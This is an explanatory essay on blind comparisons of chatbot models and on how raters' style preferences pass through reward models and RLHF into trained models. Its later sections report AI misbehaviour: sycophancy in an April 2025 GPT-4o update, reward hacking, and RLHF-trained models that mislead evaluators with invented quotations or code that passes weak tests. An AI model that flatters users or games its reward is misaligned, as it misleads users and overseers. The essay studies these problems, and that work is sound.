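| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

Karpathy called the older model only "GPT4", but it was almost certainly GPT-4o. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) names GPT-4o, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?* names GPT-4o-latest, a version that OpenAI updated regularly. This matters because Karpathy said GPT-4.5 used ten times the computing power in its initial training relative to the original GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-4o came later and, as Interconnects points out, was a smaller model that OpenAI could refine much faster.

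GPT-4.5 averaged 41% of the vote. More voters would not have made that average much more reliable, because they would have judged the same five pairs of answers. Treating the five results as a small sample of comic prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 52%, which includes an even split. Karpathy chose the prompts to exercise what he expected to be GPT-4.5's strengths, not at random, so any bias should have favored it.

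OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that the company's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. It doesn't say whether the testers knew which model was which. The highest figure was for professional queries, which rarely involve creative writing like a black hole's to-do list, so both results could be right.

### "High taste"

The results surprised Karpathy. *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (TBPN Digest, 2025) reports that he had found GPT-4.5 better in all five cases and attributed the difference to "high taste". On this view, he could notice a sharper joke or a cleverer rhyme that most voters missed.

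His own test was not blind, though. He knew which answers came from GPT-4.5, and he had expected it to improve on this kind of task. Interconnects warns that people excited by AI's progress were as likely to imagine such a subtle improvement as to notice a real one.

In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he judged the five pairs without trying to work out which model was which, and agreed with the public on four of them. In the three cases where he chose GPT-4o, he thought both answers were bad and picked the slightly less awful one. A poll that records only which answer voters prefer can't show that they disliked both, so a 65% majority may look like enthusiasm even if many voters had only a weak preference.

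The taste explanation could still be right. Careful judges notice factual errors that a crowd misses, and they may also be better at noticing weak punchlines. But Mowshowitz sees a risk of circularity if "taste" means liking whatever people with taste like. A better test would be to have professional comedy writers judge unlabelled answers, and check whether they agree with one another and favour GPT-4.5. Without such a test, anyone whose favourite model lost could blame the voters' poor taste.

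In a later post that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy himself described an "evaluation crisis" and feared that informal checks like his were misleading because they use too few examples and leave too much room for confirmation bias.

### A different result on Chatbot Arena

Within days, GPT-4.5 had come first in another blind test, Chatbot Arena. Sharma (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!*, reports that it led after more than 3,200 votes, including in the ranking with style control. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* lists creative writing among the categories it led.

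Arena visitors write their own prompts, so this result is based on far more than five questions and is much better evidence of what voters preferred in general. GPT-4.5 may still have been worse at Karpathy's kind of comedy, since "creative writing" also includes stories, speeches and other writing.

GPT-4.5 initially led GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late March, and Geekflare reports that the new version matched or surpassed GPT-4.5 at a tenth of the price. The name "GPT-4o" therefore covered several models during 2025, and the version that won Karpathy's poll in February was not the one that users missed in August.

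Some of GPT-4.5's clearest gains were in factual accuracy. OpenAI reports that it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, wrote that it extracted 19 percentage points more of the required details from legal contracts than GPT-4o did. Voters could not notice either improvement because none of the five comic prompts had a correct answer.

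### The GPT-5 backlash

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed its older models from ChatGPT. Sam Altman had promised the company's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", but many users soon complained on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose routines were disrupted because they had relied on the older models for work. Others felt the loss personally, including one who wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

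Altman announced GPT-4o's return within three days. He wrote that people were more attached to particular AI models than they had been to earlier technologies, and called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, mentions several other problems at the launch, including severe usage limits that were temporary but looked permanent and a broken router (the software that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a question). He also thought many people disliked the new model's personality and that it was not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o for typical everyday use.

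A blind test can separate some of these complaints. If researchers send the same prompt directly to both models, the router and usage limits don't affect the comparison, and participants don't have to give up a favourite model. If people still choose GPT-4o's answers, something in those answers must appeal to them.

### The anonymous voting site

An anonymous developer, known on X as @flowersslop, built a website for comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and in each they picked between two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, one from each model. At the end, the site showed which model they had preferred.

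The developer used gpt-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first. The developer gave both models the same instruction to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

These choices limit what we can conclude from the votes. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5 made 80% fewer factual errors in its reasoning mode, which the test left out. One Reddit user, who had been attached to GPT-4.5, complained that GPT-5 replied with a single sentence instead of "a little paragraph with an exclamation point". Most of that difference disappears when both models are told to be brief, so that instruction may also have hidden what some people missed about earlier models.

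According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. That majority could reflect who chose to post. Suppose 1,000 people finish the test and exactly half prefer each model. If 12% of those who preferred GPT-5 post their result and 10% of the others do, GPT-5 gets 60 of the 110 posts, or 55%. Posting rates could easily differ this much, since someone who had complained loudly about GPT-5 might find it funny, or embarrassing, to discover that they liked it better.

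The tool received more than 213,000 views, but the view count doesn't show how many people finished the test or retook it because they disliked their first result.

A short test also often misidentifies which model a person prefers. Someone who prefers GPT-5's answers 60% of the time will choose GPT-4o more often in 32% of five-round tests and 13% of twenty-round tests. When people post only the winner, a 3–2 result looks the same as a 5–0 result.

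A very lopsided result in the long test is more informative. Someone with no preference would choose GPT-4o in 17 or more of 20 rounds only about 0.1% of the time, so a visitor with that score has good reason to think they prefer its answers. The site was therefore more useful for checking one's own preference than for estimating other people's.

### Surge AI's 850 conversations

Surge AI ran a more careful comparison with 490 paid evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes per conversation. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal topics, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. Surge AI left out science, technology and advanced reasoning.

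The evaluators saw answers labelled "Model A" and "Model B", and the company randomised the labels for each conversation. The company describes the study as double-blind. Like the voting site, it used a chat version of GPT-5, but it left the emoji and bulleted lists in the answers. Evaluators rated each model on 13 questions about qualities such as tone, length and emotional intelligence, explained their ratings in writing, and said which answer was better overall.

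GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied. That is about 408 wins against 366. A sign test, which leaves out the ties, measures how surprising this gap would be if people were really split evenly:

$$z = \frac{408 - 366}{\sqrt{408 + 366}} \approx 1.5, \qquad p \approx 0.13.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. GPT-4o won 53% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 56%. Rounding doesn't change the conclusion, because the p-value would be about 0.07 even if the unrounded figures were 48.5% and 42.5%.

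The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 850 comparisons came from 490 people and one person's choices are not independent. If GPT-4o's true share is 53%, Surge AI would have needed roughly 2,700 decided comparisons to detect that lead reliably, more than three times as many as it had.

Surge AI first writes that the evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, which fairly describes the sample, but its conclusion calls the same result a "clear preference", which the numbers don't support.

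The count of ties is also uncertain. The main text describes a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, but the appendix lists eight options with no midpoint. With eight options, people who saw no difference still had to lean towards A or B, so the 9% depends on how the company counted those who were unsure.

Surge AI sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers. It paid for this study itself and ran it without working with any of those developers. It has a commercial interest in showing that paid judges find things that benchmarks miss, but no obvious reason to want GPT-4o to win. Readers can redo the main calculation from the figures it published.

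### The differences in manner

The evaluators agreed more about what the models were like than about which was better. They reported a problem with sycophancy in 9% of their ratings of GPT-4o and 2% of their ratings of GPT-5. With 850 conversations, that is about 77 cases against 17, a difference far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had also reported a fall in sycophancy, from 14.5% to under 6% on its own measure, after an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April.

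In one conversation, a user was frustrated by their lack of success in dating. GPT-4o offered reassurance and warned against self-criticism, while GPT-5 suggested working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5 because it offered practical advice as well as sympathy. Another evaluator found GPT-5's advice useful and well organised but preferred GPT-4o, which felt like a friend who had understood the emotion behind the request.

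GPT-5 asked follow-up questions more often, and some people took this as a sign that it was listening. But some found its formulaic offers mechanical. Evaluators said that more than half of each model's answers sounded robotic, though the share was lower for GPT-4o.

These comments make it unlikely that the close result came only from indifferent people choosing at random. People wanted different things from a conversation, and sometimes the same person wanted solutions on one occasion and sympathy on another. We can't tell from the 48% and 43% how much of the split comes from differences between people and how much from differences between situations. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people compare the models many times.

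The blinding may also have been imperfect. The backlash had made GPT-4o's warmth and GPT-5's coolness well known, so an evaluator who saw a row of emoji could easily have guessed which model wrote it. The questions in the appendix don't ask evaluators which model they thought wrote each response. Some who recognised GPT-4o may have favoured it because they sympathised with its supporters, while others who had read about GPT-5's benchmark scores could have favoured GPT-5.

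### Manner, capability and the loss of a choice

Many evaluators who didn't see the models' names chose GPT-4o's answers and gave reasons that matched the public complaints. The backlash was therefore not only about a familiar name or the loss of a choice. Users who called GPT-5 cold were describing, at least in part, a real difference in how it wrote.

That doesn't make GPT-4o the better model overall. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o in *GDPval*, whose judges also didn't see the models' names but were assessing legal documents and spreadsheets. Raters can detect a large difference in quality between the models' work on a difficult spreadsheet, but probably only a small one between their replies to someone complaining about their day, so votes on those replies depend more on style.

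Some personal questions still have better and worse answers. If GPT-4o reassures a person who needs to change something, they may enjoy the conversation but end up worse off. Surge AI's evaluators could say which advice they preferred, but a blind vote at the end of a conversation can't show which advice worked.

The size of the backlash is also weak evidence of the average preference. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer. If only 1% of them strongly preferred GPT-4o, that would be seven million people, enough to fill forums with complaints even if everyone else was indifferent or pleased. People who liked GPT-5 had less reason to post, since they weren't asking for a model to be restored.

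VentureBeat reports that OpenAI responded partly by promising to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and adding four preset personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd). The company also kept GPT-4o available to people who still wanted it.

### Comparing the 2026 releases

Arena compares newer models through blind votes, using a published method. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 tied there with the older Claude Opus 4.6 despite better benchmark results. This resembles the GPT-5 case only loosely, because Surge AI covered only personal topics and, unlike Arena, did not adjust for length and formatting.

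Surge AI's study is also much less precise than Arena. Converted to Arena's scale, GPT-4o led GPT-5 by about 19 points in the study, but the confidence interval runs from roughly 6 points behind to 43 points ahead. A study of that size would often miss a gap like the 23 points between Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 4.6 on Arena that month.

A fuller comparison of a new model with its predecessor would include both personal and technical tasks and report them separately. For example, a new model might win 47% of votes on personal conversations and 70% on technical work. If nine in ten prompts were personal, it would win 49% overall and appear slightly worse than the old model. If half were personal, it would win 58.5% and appear clearly better, even though only the mix of prompts had changed.

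## How style preferences pass into trained models

If the people who supply preference data lean slightly towards longer or warmer answers, training can turn that leaning into a model's habit.

### From a vote to a reward

Write *r* for the reward model's score for an answer. For each pair in the preference data, training adjusts the scores to reduce

$$\text{Loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right).$$

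A reward model is trained to score the answers people chose above the ones they rejected. Its loss is 0.31 if it gives the chosen answer 1 and the rejected one 0, and 1.31 if it reverses those scores. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of the pairs, the model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, whatever people's reasons were. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, since a labeller may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong.

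Training a chatbot to earn high scores from such a model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how much any preference can change the chatbot. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, so it can learn the same preferences.

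### The best of sixteen

A simple form of selection shows how much a small leaning matters. A model writes 16 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward:

$$\text{reward} = q + b\,s.$$

Here *q* is an answer's quality and *s* is how much of some style feature it has, both measured in standard deviations from the model's average. The weight *b* is how strongly the reward model rewards that feature. For now, *q* and *s* are independent and normally distributed.

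The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average. Because the variances of independent parts add up, the reward has a standard deviation of √(1 + *b*²). The winning answer's extra reward divides between quality and style in the ratio 1 to *b*², which gives

$$\text{gain in } q = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \text{gain in } s = \frac{1.77\,b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

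| Weight on style (*b*) | Gain in quality | Gain in style | Part of the extra reward due to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 0.35 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |

With *b* = 0.5, the answer with more of a style feature gets the higher reward in about 65% of random pairs, a fairly mild preference. But the average winner has more of that feature than about 79% of the answers the model wrote before training. If the feature is bullet points, a model trained to write like the winners will use noticeably more of them.

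Quality still rises by 1.58, only 0.19 less than it would with no preference for style. Users who call the new model better are therefore right, but they may overrate the improvement because style accounts for a fifth of what they like.

The split shifts toward style if the model has little room to improve. Suppose its answers vary in quality by only 0.3 instead of 1, perhaps because the questions are far too hard or too easy. With *b* still at 0.5, selection adds 0.27 to quality and 1.51 to style. Selection can act only on differences between the answers, and these answers differ mostly in style.

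Real training differs from a single choice among 16 answers, and quality and style are rarely independent. If a list makes an answer clearer, for example, some of the gain in *s* is useful.

### Early findings on length and flattery

Researchers have long seen models exploit faulty rewards, a behavior they call *reward hacking*. In a standard example from 2016, a program meant to win a boat race instead circled to hit the same target repeatedly. Singhal and colleagues found a similar problem with text in 2023. When they trained a language model to score highly on a reward model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the language model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

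*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that optimising answers to score well on a model of human preferences sometimes made them less truthful and more likely to agree with the user.

Developers can easily notice that a model's answers have become too long, but they have more trouble noticing that its mistakes have become harder to spot, because they can miss the same mistakes that human raters miss.

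### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training could have that effect. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to pass a set of tests.

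For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of such arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes per story question or ten minutes per program, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

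| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not simply making less effort.

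The evaluators' comments help explain this effect. Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote. In terms of *q* + *s* + *e*, training lowered *q*, the difference in quality that a rater can detect.

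Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the story at all. The model had no good way to find the correct answer and was not rewarded for correctness, so it could increase its reward only by sounding right. This is the selection example with almost no variation in quality.

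When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with whole stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement must have come from using whole stories. They repeated only the setting with Chatbot Arena votes, one of three, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had truncated about a third of the problems, a milder version of the same fault.

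Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment is still good evidence of what can happen when a reward can't measure correctness, though poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question the size of the effect.

### An AI judge and a sarcastic answer

Many developers use AI judges to test their training because human votes are slow and expensive. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test of this kind. It takes 500 questions from Chatbot Arena and has an AI judge compare a model's answer to each one with GPT-4's answer.

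Each judge rated style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately and also gave an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

A correlation of 0.999 looks damning, but it doesn't show that style caused the verdict. A judge who likes an answer may give it a high mark for style as well, much as Hosking's crowd workers found factual errors in answers they already disliked. The second experiment is stronger because the researchers changed the answers of one model and measured how much its score fell:

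| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an irritating, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized the sarcastic answers about seven times as heavily as the wrong ones, even though the sarcastic answers were still accurate. Part of the difference arose because sarcasm affected every sentence and the error affected only one. Extreme compression may also have removed useful explanation. Even so, most people who need a correct answer would choose a sarcastic but accurate answer over one with an error.

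To find out whether pleasing such a judge went with progress elsewhere, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 tests with answer keys and about 152,000 questions. They took three models that had already learned to follow instructions and gave each a further round of preference training with DPO. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model's first training set | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | AI judge's score |
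|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The losses in knowledge exceed the margin of error, but the differences in instruction following fall within it. Magpie also became clearly safer, so its higher score from the judge reflected some real improvement.

The preference data for this training came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and the standard judge was also a version of GPT-4. The models may have learned to match GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 judged them. Human votes might have produced a different result.

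The claim in the paper's abstract that AI judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong. Across eight leading models, the AI-judged Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have answer keys. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be absent or very strong. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.65 and 0.68.

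### How a leaning grows in the reward model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces the biases of four reward models to their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people picked the answer with a list or similar formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time. On rewritten answers with much the same content, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

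The 65.5% and 89.5% figures measure different things, so the increase doesn't necessarily show amplification. In the training pairs, the answers also differed in content, which often decided the vote. When content is equal, a reward model with even a slight bias toward lists will pick the list almost every time, because nothing else separates the scores. People also liked most of the structured rewrites.

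A better sign of a problem is that people and reward models had opposite preferences. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Training a chatbot on that reward model would push it towards features that people mildly disliked.

Some data sets have only modest biases to pass on. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in the data it examined. Polite phrases were almost equally common in chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen ones were only slightly more joyful or loving. These results suggest little bias toward flattery, though a count of polite phrases would miss an answer that agrees with a user's mistake. Even modest biases can matter, since *b* = 0.2 shifts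 style by about a third of a standard deviation in the table for the best of 16.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon found that it flattered them. The model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

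OpenAI believes that the changes, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

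Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Its prepared tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model.
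- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests could not have been much of a check on the new reward, because the tests and the reward relied on the same feedback buttons. If people press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training on that feedback produces a more agreeable model, which will also score higher in an A/B test that counts thumbs-up presses.

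The testers knew which model they were judging, which could have biased them, but their unease was closer to the truth than the measurements from users. The testers were checking whether the model behaved as it should, while users were reacting to individual answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback can miss bad advice, because a user who feels supported at first may not find out until weeks later that the advice was bad.

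By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Llama 4's arena variant

The same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The version that people could download was different. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

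LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the variant's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The variant fell from second place to fifth under style control. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a user's post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

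The drop to fifth is small compared with the gap between second and 32nd, so length and Markdown, which style control adjusts for, seem to explain only part of the variant's success. The rest could be due to tone and emoticons, which style control did not cover, or to more helpful answers. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much each contributed, because the company never released the variant.

Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Heise also notes that the rules did not specifically forbid such versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a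 researcher like me what to do*.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had also tested many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena before Llama 4's release. A company could test several variants and publish only the score of the one it released. This is the same kind of selection as in the best-of-16 example, but it chooses among whole models instead of answers and uses voters' judgments instead of a reward model's scores.

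Such a choice can raise a score in two ways, and the first is luck. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

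The second is a real difference in what voters like. Two versions of a larger model, both good enough to release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap a little larger than chance would usually produce.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* deals mainly with score inflation from luck. It puts this inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also objects that the larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between the models. That objection is sound, and the paper also gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

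LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's researchers work. It promised to state plainly that any developer may test several variants. It also promised to mark scores as provisional after more than ten parallel tests, until 2,000 new votes had come in.

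If a company gains votes by picking the variant with the most appealing manner, new votes won't remove that gain, because later voters will mostly share the earlier voters' taste. The Decoder reports that LMArena wrote that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is true for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, but less true for a buyer who takes the score as a measure of capability.

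The paper also measured how much a developer can gain by training on the arena's data. The researchers trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from arena battles. The models' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge with an answer key, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over to general knowledge.

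LMArena objects that an AI judge, not voters, decided those win rates. The experiment also can't show whether training on arena battles gave the model a more popular style or just more practice on the kinds of questions visitors ask. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Penalties, altered pairs and answer keys

The simplest remedy is to subtract something for length:

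$$\text{adjusted reward} = r - \gamma \times \text{length}.$$

The developer has to choose γ, and the right value is hard to know. In the best-of-16 example, length is the style feature and the taste for it is *b* = 0.5. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3, selection without a penalty adds 1.63 to quality and 1.13 to length. With a penalty that exactly cancels the taste, selection adds 1.77 to quality and 0.53 to length. Length still rises because longer answers tend to be better. A penalty twice as large makes answers shorter than they were before selection, and quality rises by only 1.54, which is worse than with no penalty. The developer can't work out *b* from votes alone, for the same reason that style control can't separate padding from useful detail.

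Developers can instead try to train the reward model to separate style from content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does this by adding training pairs in which an answer rewritten with more padding, jargon or flattery is labeled as the worse one. After this training, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority human judgment on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with more of these features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady.

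That is a useful improvement, but the reward models' preferences still differed from people's on almost a third of the pairs. Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect reward model, because only three people judged each pair. The method also corrects only the features that somebody thought to exaggerate, and training may teach a chatbot to use others.

For mathematics and code, a developer can reward answers that pass a check instead of answers that people prefer. Wen and colleagues tried this as a comparison. When they rewarded true correctness, the models became more correct, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The check has to be good, though. Their programming reward was also a check, but it ran only the two simplest tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

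A correct model may still give bad explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text, with hints from a language model on what to look for. With hints from leading models, 2,452 volunteers were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, barely better than guessing.

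Shu and colleagues used those decisions to train a program that predicts what a reader will decide after seeing a hint. They then rewarded a model for hints that the program predicted would lead readers to the right answer, with a small penalty for length. In a new randomised experiment, readers with these hints were right 63.8% of the time, more than eight percentage points better than readers with hints from a model trained on human preference or from one trained only to get the answer right itself. The gain was similar on a second task, guessing a politician's party from a speech.

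This comes closer than a vote to measuring what most users want from an explanation. But it is expensive because it needs thousands of human decisions, each with a known right answer. Nobody has such an answer for some requests, such as advice about a quarrel with a friend.

### How much training still rests on preference

Developers more readily disclose what goes into their training than how much of each part they use. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with a range of rewards. These take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI does not say how heavily it weights each reward. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta described training Llama 4 with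 a light round of training on example answers, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO.

Arena votes may also pass style preferences into trained models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data by early 2025. The researchers think companies probably use such data to improve their models, but having the data doesn't prove that they trained on it.

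Open data sets are easier to inspect, and much of their preference data does not come from people. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the parts of a widely used mixture of about 796,000 examples. GPT-4 labelled the largest part, UltraFeedback, which makes up 43% of the total. Only about a third comes from collections labelled by people or drawn from Reddit users' reactions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that AI feedback is cheaper and has broader coverage.

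Replacing human labellers with an AI doesn't remove the preference for style, since AI judges favoured vague and flattering answers more than people did. Rewards based on checking whether answers are correct avoid this problem, but only for tasks where answers can be checked. Outsiders can't tell how much each kind of feedback will shape a company's next model without knowing how heavily the company weights it.
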